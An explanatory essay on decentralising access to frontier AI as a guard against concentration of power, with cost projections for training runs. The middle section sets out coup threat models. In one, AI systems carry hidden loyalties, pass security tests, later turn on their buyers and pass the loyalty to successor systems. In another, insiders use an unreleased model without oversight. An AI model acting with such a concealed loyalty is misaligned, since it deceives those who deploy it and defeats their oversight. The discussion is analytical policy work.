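# Decentralising access to advanced AI: can it prevent concentration of power, and will cost allow it?

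## What does it mean to decentralise access to advanced AI?

Decentralising access to advanced AI means spreading the ability to use, run, alter and build the most capable AI systems among many people and organisations, so that no single company or government has that ability alone. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Supporters see wide access mainly as a protection, arguing that a small group will find it harder to dominate everyone else with AI if everyone else has capable AI too. Critics reply that wide access also equips criminals and hostile states. Others think the debate makes little practical difference, because rising costs will mean that only national governments and the largest firms can afford the best systems, whatever anyone prefers.

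People on all sides use "access" loosely. It can mean subscribing to a chatbot or owning a data centre, and a person may have the first with no prospect of the second. The difference is easier to understand if you know roughly how developers make a model and what it takes to run one.

### Training a model and running it

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a large model has many billions of them. During training, a computer feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. Researchers call the remaining error the loss, and they measure it on text they kept out of training. Later training teaches the model to follow instructions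 and to refuse some of them.

All of this takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips, most of them in data centres. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook chapter, distinguishes the compute used to run a model, called inference compute, from the compute used to train it. The developer pays for training once, while whoever runs the model, often someone else, pays for every answer.

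Developers have spent more and more on training because more compute has, so far, reliably produced better models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls in a regular pattern as model size, data and compute grow, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest form of such a scaling law:

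L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C, and L∞ is a floor that more compute cannot lower. A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The exponent α is usually small, so returns diminish quickly. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove only about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that part would take about a million times the compute.

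Firms pay for such steps partly because the law lets them estimate the gain before committing to an expensive run. Small falls in loss have also accompanied large gains in what models can do. But the law is only a fit to past experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against treating it as a universal theorem.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Away from the frontier, know-how matters more, because better techniques greatly reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Developers who can pay for the most chips therefore have an advantage in the newest capabilities, while older ones become cheaper to reproduce.

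### A ladder of access

Application programming interface (API) access means using a model through its owner's servers, so the owner can monitor, limit or end that use. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, whether or not its training data and code are public.

The table lists six levels of access, from the least control to the most. It uses the same example throughout, an imagined university laboratory that searches hospital records for unreported drug side effects.

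| Rung | What the laboratory can do | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model through an API | Send records to the owner's servers and get answers back, at the owner's price and under the owner's rules | The owner, by closing the account, withdrawing the model or raising the price; a government that orders the owner to do so |
| Adapting a model | Train it further on the laboratory's own examples, so that it copes with doctors' shorthand | The owner, if the adapted version sits on the owner's servers |
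| Holding the weights | Run the model inside the hospital, study its workings, remove its restrictions, and keep one version for years so that others can repeat the results | Nobody can recall the file, though a legislature or court can forbid its use |
| Having compute to run many copies | Search a whole country's records in days, with thousands of copies at work | The cloud provider, the funder who pays the bill, or a state that controls the supply of chips |
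| Training a new frontier model | Choose what the model learns from, what it refuses and who may have it | Chip suppliers, cloud providers, investors and regulators |
| Having a say in governance | Help decide which models developers may build and who may use them | Whoever runs the process, unless the law protects the right to take part |

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues describe a range of options for developers, from systems known only to a select group of developers to complete systems that anyone can download. The options in between are access for approved applicants, hosted access, and downloads that leave out some components.

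The laboratory's situation changes most when it obtains the weights. It no longer has to send patients' records out of the building, and the model's owner can no longer replace the model halfway through a study. The change is also hard to undo. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and others whom it approved case by case. A week later, according to Seger and colleagues, the weights were circulating publicly on a file-sharing network.

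Model weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. Seger and colleagues point out that large models need significant compute to run, and they suggest cloud services, grants of computer time or smaller versions of a model as remedies. The amount of hardware matters too. If a laboratory and a large company have the same weights, but the laboratory can run three copies and the company three million, they do not have comparable power.

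A laboratory that has the weights of a current frontier model still depends on another developer for the next one. It can improve the model it has, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that further development and fine-tuning often cost much less than creating a new model, which it calls prohibitively expensive. But whoever trains the next frontier model decides whether to release it, and only a handful of companies can afford that training, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025).

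A say in governance is the highest level because governance decisions, such as a licensing law, can allow or block access at every level below it. It is also the only level that requires no chips. The laboratory's staff could have either a vote on AI policy or a model without having the other.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

The same confusion affects "democratisation", the slogan under which companies and governments usually promote wide access. Seger and colleagues find that AI companies use the word for four different aims.

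Democratising use means making AI tools cheap and easy for many people to use, as Microsoft proposed when it spoke of putting intelligence into every application. Democratising development means letting more people design and build the systems. One example is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages, which more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year with French government funding. Democratising profits, often called democratising "benefits", means sharing out the money made from AI. One proposal, the Windfall Clause, would bind firms that sign it to give away a meaningful part of their profits once these pass a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Democratising governance means spreading influence over decisions about AI through legislation, public hearings or assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

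A policy can advance one of these aims without advancing the others. A government that buys every citizen a chatbot subscription widens use, but the supplier still builds the model, keeps the profit and writes the rules. A company that publishes its model's weights widens development, but may do so without consulting anyone. The aims can also conflict. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using an AI tool for discovering drugs, and a malicious user could use it to find toxins. If the public were properly consulted and chose to restrict the tool, governance would become more democratic, but fewer people could use the tool.

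In such cases Seger and colleagues give governance priority. They argue that access has no value of its own but gets it from the interests and wishes of the people it affects, and that anyone who means only "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". This is persuasive where a fair process exists. They concede that existing democratic institutions can get stuck in political quarrels and have no reach beyond the borders of democratic states. Anyone who fears that a small group will capture those institutions also has a reason to want some access that does not depend on them.

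### Market concentration and political domination

Concentration of power here means a state in which one person or small group can impose decisions that others can no longer check or reverse. Stead and Hobbs reach a similar definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, starting from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way despite resistance. In their extreme case, AI enables an actor to gain power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it.

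Market concentration is a more ordinary condition, in which a few firms make most of the sales or own most of the supply. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These firms can charge high prices and favour some customers over others, but they also obey court orders, pay taxes and face rivals. No company yet earns as much as 1% of world GDP, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment from concentration to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

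Domination can also arise without a concentrated market. A head of government whose army and police ran on AI systems loyal to him personally might rule unchecked without violating competition law, even in a country where dozens of AI companies competed for customers.

The two conditions are still connected. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that a firm that dominates its market has the money and the motive to buy political influence, so economic and political concentration feed each other. Much writing on the subject does not separate the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, puts the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits into a single category, so a high ranking would not show which worried the experts more.

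Access alone may not prevent domination, because everybody could have the product while hardly anybody has control. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) finds that benefits may spread widely while decision-making power and economic returns stay with a few companies. One of the routes to extreme concentration that Stead and Hobbs describe is a developer making its systems widely available while capturing almost all of the economic gain. Both outcomes are possible even if the whole population has API access.

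### From open research to closed models

The best-known early statement of the idea came from OpenAI, the later maker of ChatGPT, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. In the founding statement now on its website, OpenAI (2015) calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". The wording at the time was the more cautious "as is possible safely", according to both MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and the copy of the press release in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*. The company said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave the political reason, which was that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI".

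In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined that reasoning. By openness he meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific insights freely and promptly. He agreed that openness would make a small group less likely to capture the future, since more developers would stay close to the front. But he worried that close competition would leave less time for safety work. If a developer needed six months to make a finished system safe, it could take them if it had a long lead, but with rivals just behind, the delay would let someone less careful overtake it. On balance, he thought openness would probably increase existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers.

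He also asked who would gain if everyone had the same algorithms. Developers would then differ mainly in computing power and data. Because money buys computing power, influence would tend to follow existing wealth and political power. But if hardware were plentiful and only one idea were missing, he thought a small group might win by adding that idea to the shared algorithms.

OpenAI moved away from openness in stages. Its founding statement referred to distributing AI itself, but a later mission page promises to distribute widely the benefits of artificial general intelligence. According to Chatham House, OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, citing the risk that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive language at scale, and disclosed still less about GPT-3 and GPT-4. In February 2023 it declared that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and talked about safely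 sharing access instead. Critics suspected that it was also protecting its market value. The French company Mistral launched as an open-source laboratory in 2023, but early the next year it kept its Mistral Large model closed.

Before OpenAI became less open, Bostrom wrote that a developer could start open and close later, getting the early benefits of openness while avoiding the later dangers, but that openness a developer can reverse is not a credible commitment to share the eventual benefits of advanced AI. After the change, outsiders kept the papers, code and weights that OpenAI had already published, but had no claim on the models that followed.

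## Why would wide access guard against concentration of power?

Elon Musk's case for giving AI to as many people as possible compresses an argument with four steps:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it power over other people.
2. If one group has such AI and nobody else does, nobody can check what the group does with that power.
3. If many people and organisations have it, some of them can resist, expose or replace a group that abuses it.
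4. Wide access therefore makes it less likely that a small group will dominate everyone else.

Critics mostly dispute the claim that many users can restrain a single abuser. Any protection also depends on the level of access, since most people have only a subscription that the model's owner can cancel.

### Power without accomplices

If only a government had advanced AI, it could undercut private firms, know far more than its critics about events in the country, flood public discussion with its own version of them, decide in seconds who gets a permit or a pension, and patrol the streets with machines. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call these kinds of power economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical. They think some AI systems already hold such power in their own right, but the case for wide access depends only on the weaker claim that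 AI adds to the power of the people who control it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) called this added human power a more likely threat than the war between machines and humanity shown in films.

Money and armies also confer power, but AI might be new in reducing a ruler's need for other people. A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on the order and soldiers to carry it out, and a president who wants to stay in office illegally needs officials to falsify the vote count. Any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do their work would remove that obstacle. A very small group, or even one person, could then seize a state, including an established democracy.

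They describe three ways to seize power using AI. First, a head of government or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey the leader alone. Second, the head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems, so that military robots pass every security test, enter service and later turn on the government that bought them. If such systems also help to design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Third, senior people in a company or a government could keep the most capable system to themselves and use its abilities in weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking to gather power until they could take over.

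*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI internally, gives a hypothetical example of exclusive access. A company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the company's next-generation system and, with no effective oversight, begin to use it for their own ends. The public would have no reason to suspect anything, since the company has not released the system.

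Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. If a parliament's investigators had the same system as the president's office, for instance, the office could not count on outthinking them. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

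Sharing access to advanced AI works best against the danger that one group will have exclusive access to it. It does little about a commander whose robots obey nobody else, because they would still obey the commander if the opposition had a copy of the model. Sharing could even make a hidden loyalty more dangerous, if many ministries and newspapers came to rely on the same compromised model. Buying from several suppliers reduces that danger, but it requires several independent developers, not just many users. Sharing access with a handful of institutions might be enough, without publishing the weights for everyone.

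The argument rests on a forecast that AI will become good enough to replace soldiers and officials, and that those in charge will let it. But the check they provide could start to disappear well before AI can do every job, because someone plotting to seize power only has to replace the people who might refuse to help.

### Does a restricted service count as access?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that some people still have exclusive access to AI, even though companies sell the use of their models to anyone with a credit card. He was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licences for companies that build or deploy them.

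Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow, supervised service. People inside the company still have the weights, so they can use the full model freely and build a better one with it, and their advantage grows with each generation. Everyone who cares about money or power would then try to get the full model by theft, by bribery, by paying to train another, or by rising to the top of a company that has one. Howard expects a licensing board to attract the same people, because it might become the most powerful body in the world.

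His alternative is to let everyone have the full model. He argues that most people are not malicious, and that security researchers, biologists and others could use it to find and counter threats. He adds that open source is "not a silver bullet". He would still regulate risky uses, make those who cause harm liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Howard is right that a subscriber and an insider have very different powers, but the size of the difference depends on what the company holds back. If the public service runs the same model and rarely refuses requests, the insider's main advantages are secrecy, freedom to retrain the model and the ability to cut off other people's access. If the company keeps its best model for itself, the difference could be enormous.

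Other parts of the essay are weaker. Howard holds both that nobody can stop weights from spreading and that restrictions will leave them with a powerful few. These claims are consistent only if leaked weights reach rich and criminal buyers but not the general public, yet he also mentions hackers who would distribute them widely. Liability after the fact suits fraud and negligence, but it needs working courts, which a successful coup would remove. His advice not to hurry rested partly on a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%, but his argument about access does not depend on that figure. He says heavy regulation will do only modest harm if AI stalls, and his warning concerns the case in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

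### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* shows how seriously specialists take concentration of power compared with other dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

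The experts considered 24 risks over the following five years, each rating only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carry on as now, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or similarly severe damage to something like democratic norms.

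Power centralisation ranked fourth in severity, with an average of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so its exact rank means little. On average, the experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nothing changed (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and 11% with precautions. When the researchers asked all the experts to name their three most concerning risks, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks was named more often, by 26.8%.

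The 18% is not an estimate of the chance of dictatorship, because the category also includes the unfair distribution of benefits. A large enough financial loss would count as catastrophic even if every democracy survived. The sample may also lean towards worry, because some experts volunteered and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The researchers found more disagreement over risks such as this one, for which history provides no base rate. They did not ask which remedies would work, so their results give a reason to take the danger seriously but no evidence for or against wide access as a remedy.

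### Four ways to restrain a powerful group

A group that could overpower others may hold back if a rival of similar ability would notice and retaliate. Only the United States had atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. After that, an American government considering a nuclear attack on Moscow had to expect one in return. With AI, the retaliation could be milder. If one company used its best model to break into a regulator's computers, a rival with an equally good model could trace the intrusion, publish the evidence and help the regulator fix the vulnerability.

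This kind of deterrence requires a few rivals near the frontier, with enough compute to act. Ten million subscribers to the offending company's own service would not strengthen it, because the company could cut them off. Rivals that deter each other can also race each other, as the nuclear powers did, so Bostrom's worry that close competition leaves less time for safety work applies here too.

Wide access lets far more people threaten to leave a supplier. For example, a newspaper might search leaked documents with one company's model and lose its account after investigating that company. If a competitor sells a similar service, or an open-weight model is good enough, the newspaper can resume work within a few days. A company that knows this has less reason to close the account. Even an older, cheaper model can give a customer this freedom if it does the job. But the threat works only on a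 supplier that wants the customer's money. It would not deter a security agency that runs its own model, or a company that earns more by using its best system privately than by selling it.

Independent scrutiny can expose an abuse before it goes far. Suppose a company trained its model to favour one political party. Researchers with an ordinary account could ask the model thousands of matched questions about each party and compare the answers. If they had the weights, they could also examine the model's internal workings and know that the company had not substituted a less biased version for the test. Howard quotes a submission to the US government in which groups at Stanford and Princeton argued that outside experts find and fix security flaws more easily in open models.

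Even so, researchers might miss a loyalty that affects a model's behaviour only in rare circumstances, and they cannot examine a model they do not have. The executive imagined in *AI Behind Closed Doors* uses an unreleased model, so public access to its predecessor would reveal nothing about the plot.

The last mechanism is bargaining power, which people keep as long as others need their cooperation. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2023), Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that five unaccountable people had acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees threatened to leave en masse. Altman returned within days. The threat worked because OpenAI could not run without its staff, and it would not have worked if AI had been doing their jobs.

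The same reasoning may apply to whole countries. According to the notes to 80,000 Hours' interview with Davidson, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, the Industrial Revolution helped democracy because nations needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and stay competitive. Artificial general intelligence could reverse that. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* relays a similar argument that strikes, consumer choice and votes may become less effective as AI replaces human labour, thought and consent.

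Wide access helps least with the loss of workers' bargaining power, which it can delay but not prevent. A worker with a good AI system may stay worth employing for longer, or may set up in business alone, and a state that depends on taxes from millions of such people has a reason to keep them content. But once the system can do the work without the worker, workers can no longer bargain by withholding their labour, even if they own a copy of the system.

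### What to spread, and who should decide

Howard would spread the models themselves, while Buterin is more selective about which technologies to promote. In *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He restated it in *d/acc* (2025) as speeding up technology in general, but above all the kinds that help people defend themselves and that distribute power instead of concentrating it in an elite.

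Buterin connected defence with political freedom in an interview, contrasting island powers, which tend to value freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. The historical comparison is very loose, but the mechanism is plausible, because people who cannot protect themselves have a strong reason to submit to someone who can. On this view, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in ordinary software would reduce the need for a powerful protector, while a tool for breaking into other people's computers might increase it, no matter how many people had a copy.

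According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin complains that both enthusiasts for AI and those who fear it have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Yet he would accept a severe limit on access in an emergency. Bitcoinist reports that he would favour a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware if he concluded that liability rules were too weak. The most powerful machines would need new signatures every week from several international bodies, and the pause could cut the world's computing capacity by 90–99% for a year or two. The signatures would cover all the machines or none, so the signatories could not shut down everyone's machines except a favourite's, but they could still shut down machines on which much of the world economy might depend.

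A newer essay, Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), starts from the opposite problem, that AI may become concentrated without anyone intending it. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote it in July after a conversation with Altman, though he says the views are his own. He recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, whose movement led to the personal computer. They wanted to replace the giant computers of companies such as IBM with small, cheap machines that would free people from large institutions.

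Barak admits that AI is moving towards larger systems that fewer organisations can afford, and he fears that concentration may be the "default path". But he argues that legislators, institutions and ordinary people can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom. He thinks no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-meaning AI. He compares an AI that acts as humanity's parent to a benevolent dictator.

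Barak also challenges the argument that AI is too dangerous to share. He notes that there were Soviet spies in the United States in the McCarthy years, and that its intelligence agencies faced real terrorists before Edward Snowden's disclosures, but says that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. These examples show that governments misuse real threats, but not how large the threat from AI is. Barak himself wants investment in safeguards and evidence about whether they work.

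His most useful point is that a centralised route may never lead to a decentralised future, just as bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. This counts against any plan in which a trusted group wins the race first and shares what it has won afterwards, because by then nobody could make it share. The essay offers little on how to distribute power in practice, beyond the principle of checks and balances and the demand that developers build it in from the start.

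### Doubts and replies

A would-be tyrant can also download an open-weight model. Someone who already commands a police force may lack only enough reliable staff to read intercepted messages, keep files on opponents and draft orders, and the model could do much of this work. A company that sells API access can at least cut off such a user.

Howard would reply that restrictions do not stop such people. Governments can afford to train models, or can steal them, so secrecy mainly disarms their opponents. This argument is more convincing for a large state than for a minor strongman who could not build a model and might not manage to steal one. For wide access to help, opponents must also gain more from it than the tyrant does, which depends partly on whether AI favours attack or defence. Sharing the most capable systems with several accountable institutions, as *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends,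 would keep those systems from many tyrants. But whoever chooses the institutions would then hold a form of power.

Wide access may also fail to guard against concentration of power because users would struggle to act together. A small group can follow one plan under one command, while millions of users have to find one another, agree on a response and trust that others will share the risk. Each has a reason to wait for somebody else to go first. OpenAI's employees did act together, but they were colleagues with a common grievance and good prospects elsewhere. One member of the Delphi panel wrote that the people affected by AI lack the agency and "systemic leverage" to reduce the risks.

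Supporters can answer that AI will make organising easier by drafting, translating and planning for people who could not pay for such help, but it will also make organisers easier to watch and infiltrate. A better answer is that courts, parliaments, trade unions, newspapers and opposition parties already exist to act for scattered people. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also look to dynamic checks and balances. If this is right, the number of users is a poor measure of protection. A national audit office with a frontier model and a budget to run it might restrain a government more than another million chatbot subscriptions.

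Giving everyone the same AI can also leave other inequalities in place. In Chile's congressional elections of March 1973, President Salvador Allende's coalition won 44% of the vote, up from 36% in 1970. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew him, ending 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that Allende could do little to stop the military from defecting. Even if every household in Chile had owned the same AI as the generals, the generals would still have had the aircraft and tanks. Equal access to AI would not equalise money either, or the compute that money buys.

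Supporters of wide access usually reply that people can check a powerful group without matching its strength. An investigator needs enough capability to find the evidence, and a bank needs enough to keep intruders out. That reply is fair while courts and voters can still act on what the investigator finds, but after a coup, better evidence might change nothing.

Inequality may also grow while everyone uses the same technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a small lead becomes proportionally larger if growth is super-exponential, which means that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Take two countries on the same path, one of them a year ahead. If both grow by a steady 10% a year, the leader always produces 10% more than the follower. Now suppose instead that after t years the follower produces 1/(10 − t) and the leader 1/(9 − t), in arbitrary units. The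 ratio between them is

(10 − t)/(9 − t)

which is about 1.1 at the start, 2 after eight years and 3 only six months later. The formula must break down before the ninth year, when it would make the leader's output infinite, and nobody knows whether AI will produce growth of this kind. If it did, the leader could also turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one by buying up rare earths, chip materials and sites for power stations before others saw their value. With steady growth, a model that reached the rest of the world a year late would still be a considerable protection. With accelerating growth, it might arrive after the leader had become too strong to challenge.

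## How much does frontier AI cost, and who can pay for it?

Several of the restraints on a powerful group require rivals who can train frontier models themselves, so it matters how many organisations can afford to. The strong form of the objection from cost is that only national governments and giant firms will build frontier models. The weak form is that fewer organisations will be able to build them, which still leaves room for a young company with good ideas and generous investors. Both forms are about the cost of training a model, not the price of using one that somebody else has trained.

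### An old prediction

Before ChatGPT existed, people already feared that training would become too expensive for "all but the richest corporations and government agencies", as *Giant Models Bankrupt Research*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, described in about October 2020. OpenAI had found that the processing power used to train the leading models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year. The article also offered some reassurance, because the cost of matching an existing result falls steeply. Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy cost $2,523 in 2017 and $13 a year later.

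Nobody could keep up elevenfold growth for long. Lohn (2023) saw signs of a slowdown in *Scaling AI*, a December 2023 brief for a Georgetown University research centre. OpenAI had taken about 250 days to get from its first GPT model to its second, then 500 to reach the third and 1,000 to reach the fourth. Using OpenAI's scaling data, Lohn calculated that a $10 million model would solve a set of programming problems 64% of the time, a $100 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model only about 91%. Developers had already scored 94.4% by adapting GPT-4.

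Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?* (August 2025) that the ability to train models was spreading. The first and most expensive stage of training was bringing smaller gains, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong models that cost far less to train than its rivals'. Later stages cost tens of millions of dollars, which many organisations can pay, though Stanley warned that this cost was growing quickly.

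The leading developers kept spending despite diminishing returns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

New developers did reach the frontier, however. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, both after DeepLearning.AI published its article. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that by March 2025 xAI had the most powerful known AI supercomputer, which contained about $7 billion of hardware.

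### What goes into the price of a training run

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) worked out what developers had paid for 41 models, each in the top ten for training compute when it was released. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

A developer that buys chips still has them after a training run, so charging the whole purchase to one model would overstate its cost. Cottier and colleagues instead charge each model with the value that the hardware loses during the run, which accountants call the amortised cost. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, because newer chips do more computing for the same money. If a cluster of chips, servers and networking equipment is worth V when training starts, and the run lasts d days, the amortised hardware cost is roughly

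V × 0.32 × d/365

where 0.32 is the continuous rate that corresponds to a 28% annual loss. A 90-day run on a cluster worth $1 billion would therefore cost about $80 million, plus electricity.

By this method, the final training run of GPT-4 cost about $40 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra about $30 million. The amortised cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch's summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1 for that rate. As a check, the researchers also priced training runs at what cloud companies charge to rent chips. These estimates were about twice as high on average, partly because large developers own their machines or negotiate private deals, but they grew at nearly the same rate.

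Before the final training run, a team runs smaller experiments, abandons failed attempts and tests the results. Cottier and colleagues estimate that this work brings total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They also estimated staff costs for four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Hardware made up 47–67% of the development cost, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff figures are rough because the researchers had to guess how much time each person on a published list of contributors, which for GPT-4 had 284 names, had spent on the model.

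A new company needs much more money up front than the amortised cost of a training run. The hardware behind GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the estimated amortised cost of the run. An established company can spread that expense over several models and years of sales, but a new one must raise the money before it has anything to sell. Renting can spread out the payments, but a cloud company may still ask for a commitment of many years before it builds the data centre.

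### From $40 million to 2030

If growth continues at a constant rate, the cost after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × g^t

where C₀ is the $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and g is the yearly growth factor. The table applies the low end of the interval, the central estimate and the high end.

| Growth per year | March 2026 | March 2027 | March 2030 | Passes $1 billion in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
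| 2.0 times | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $5 billion | late 2027 |
| 2.4 times | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $18 billion | late 2026 |
| 3.1 times | $1.2 billion | $3.7 billion | $110 billion | early 2026 |

Cottier and colleagues project that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. This holds at the central growth rate but not at the low one. The starting figure, GPT-4's cost, is also uncertain. If it was twice as high, as rental prices might suggest, costs growing at the central rate would reach each level nine or ten months sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, which would be well ahead of the trend.

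The estimated cost of one training run in 2030 ranges from $5 billion to $110 billion. Many large companies and middle-sized countries could find $5 billion for a project they considered vital, but hardly anyone could spend $110 billion. The range may be too narrow, because it reflects only uncertainty about past growth and not the chance that growth will speed up or stop.

### What developers spend in 2026

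Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It published these figures in October 2026, when it filed for an initial public offering. Tom's Hardware estimates that about $2.4 billion of the 2026 spending went on serving paying customers and at most $0.6 billion on free use of Claude, leaving at least $5.9 billion for training, research and the company's own use. The split is approximate because Anthropic uses a single pool of computers for all these purposes.

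These accounts do not show whether any single training run has cost more than $1 billion. If all $5.9 billion had gone into one model, dividing by Cottier and colleagues' range of 1.2 to 4 would put its final run between $1.5 billion and $4.9 billion. But Anthropic develops several lines of models, and its employees use Claude in their daily work, so any one run could have cost well under $1 billion.

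OpenAI does not expect to list its shares before 2027, so less is public about its costs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. According to these reports, the company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. OpenAI is also the main partner in Stargate, a plan to build $500 billion worth of data centres.

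Developers have committed to spend much more in the years ahead than they spend now. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments totalled about $900.9 billion by November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Some contracts run until 2036 and some allow Anthropic to withdraw, so it may never spend the full amount. Still, Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals with stated amounts would average $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. In spring 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year.

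Ordinary start-up funding could not cover such bills. In November Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Its earlier money came largely from companies that also supply it. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. Both rent computing power to Anthropic, sell Claude through their cloud services and offer competing models. Anthropic also rents chips from a company set up to borrow money and buy them, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing the debt. The first such deal raised $35 billion.

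These ties mean that rivals may not be fully independent. Anthropic competes with Google for customers and could expose an abuse by Google, but it would have reason to hesitate because Google is a shareholder and supplies its chips. A small developer might have even less freedom, since it could not buy from several suppliers at once.

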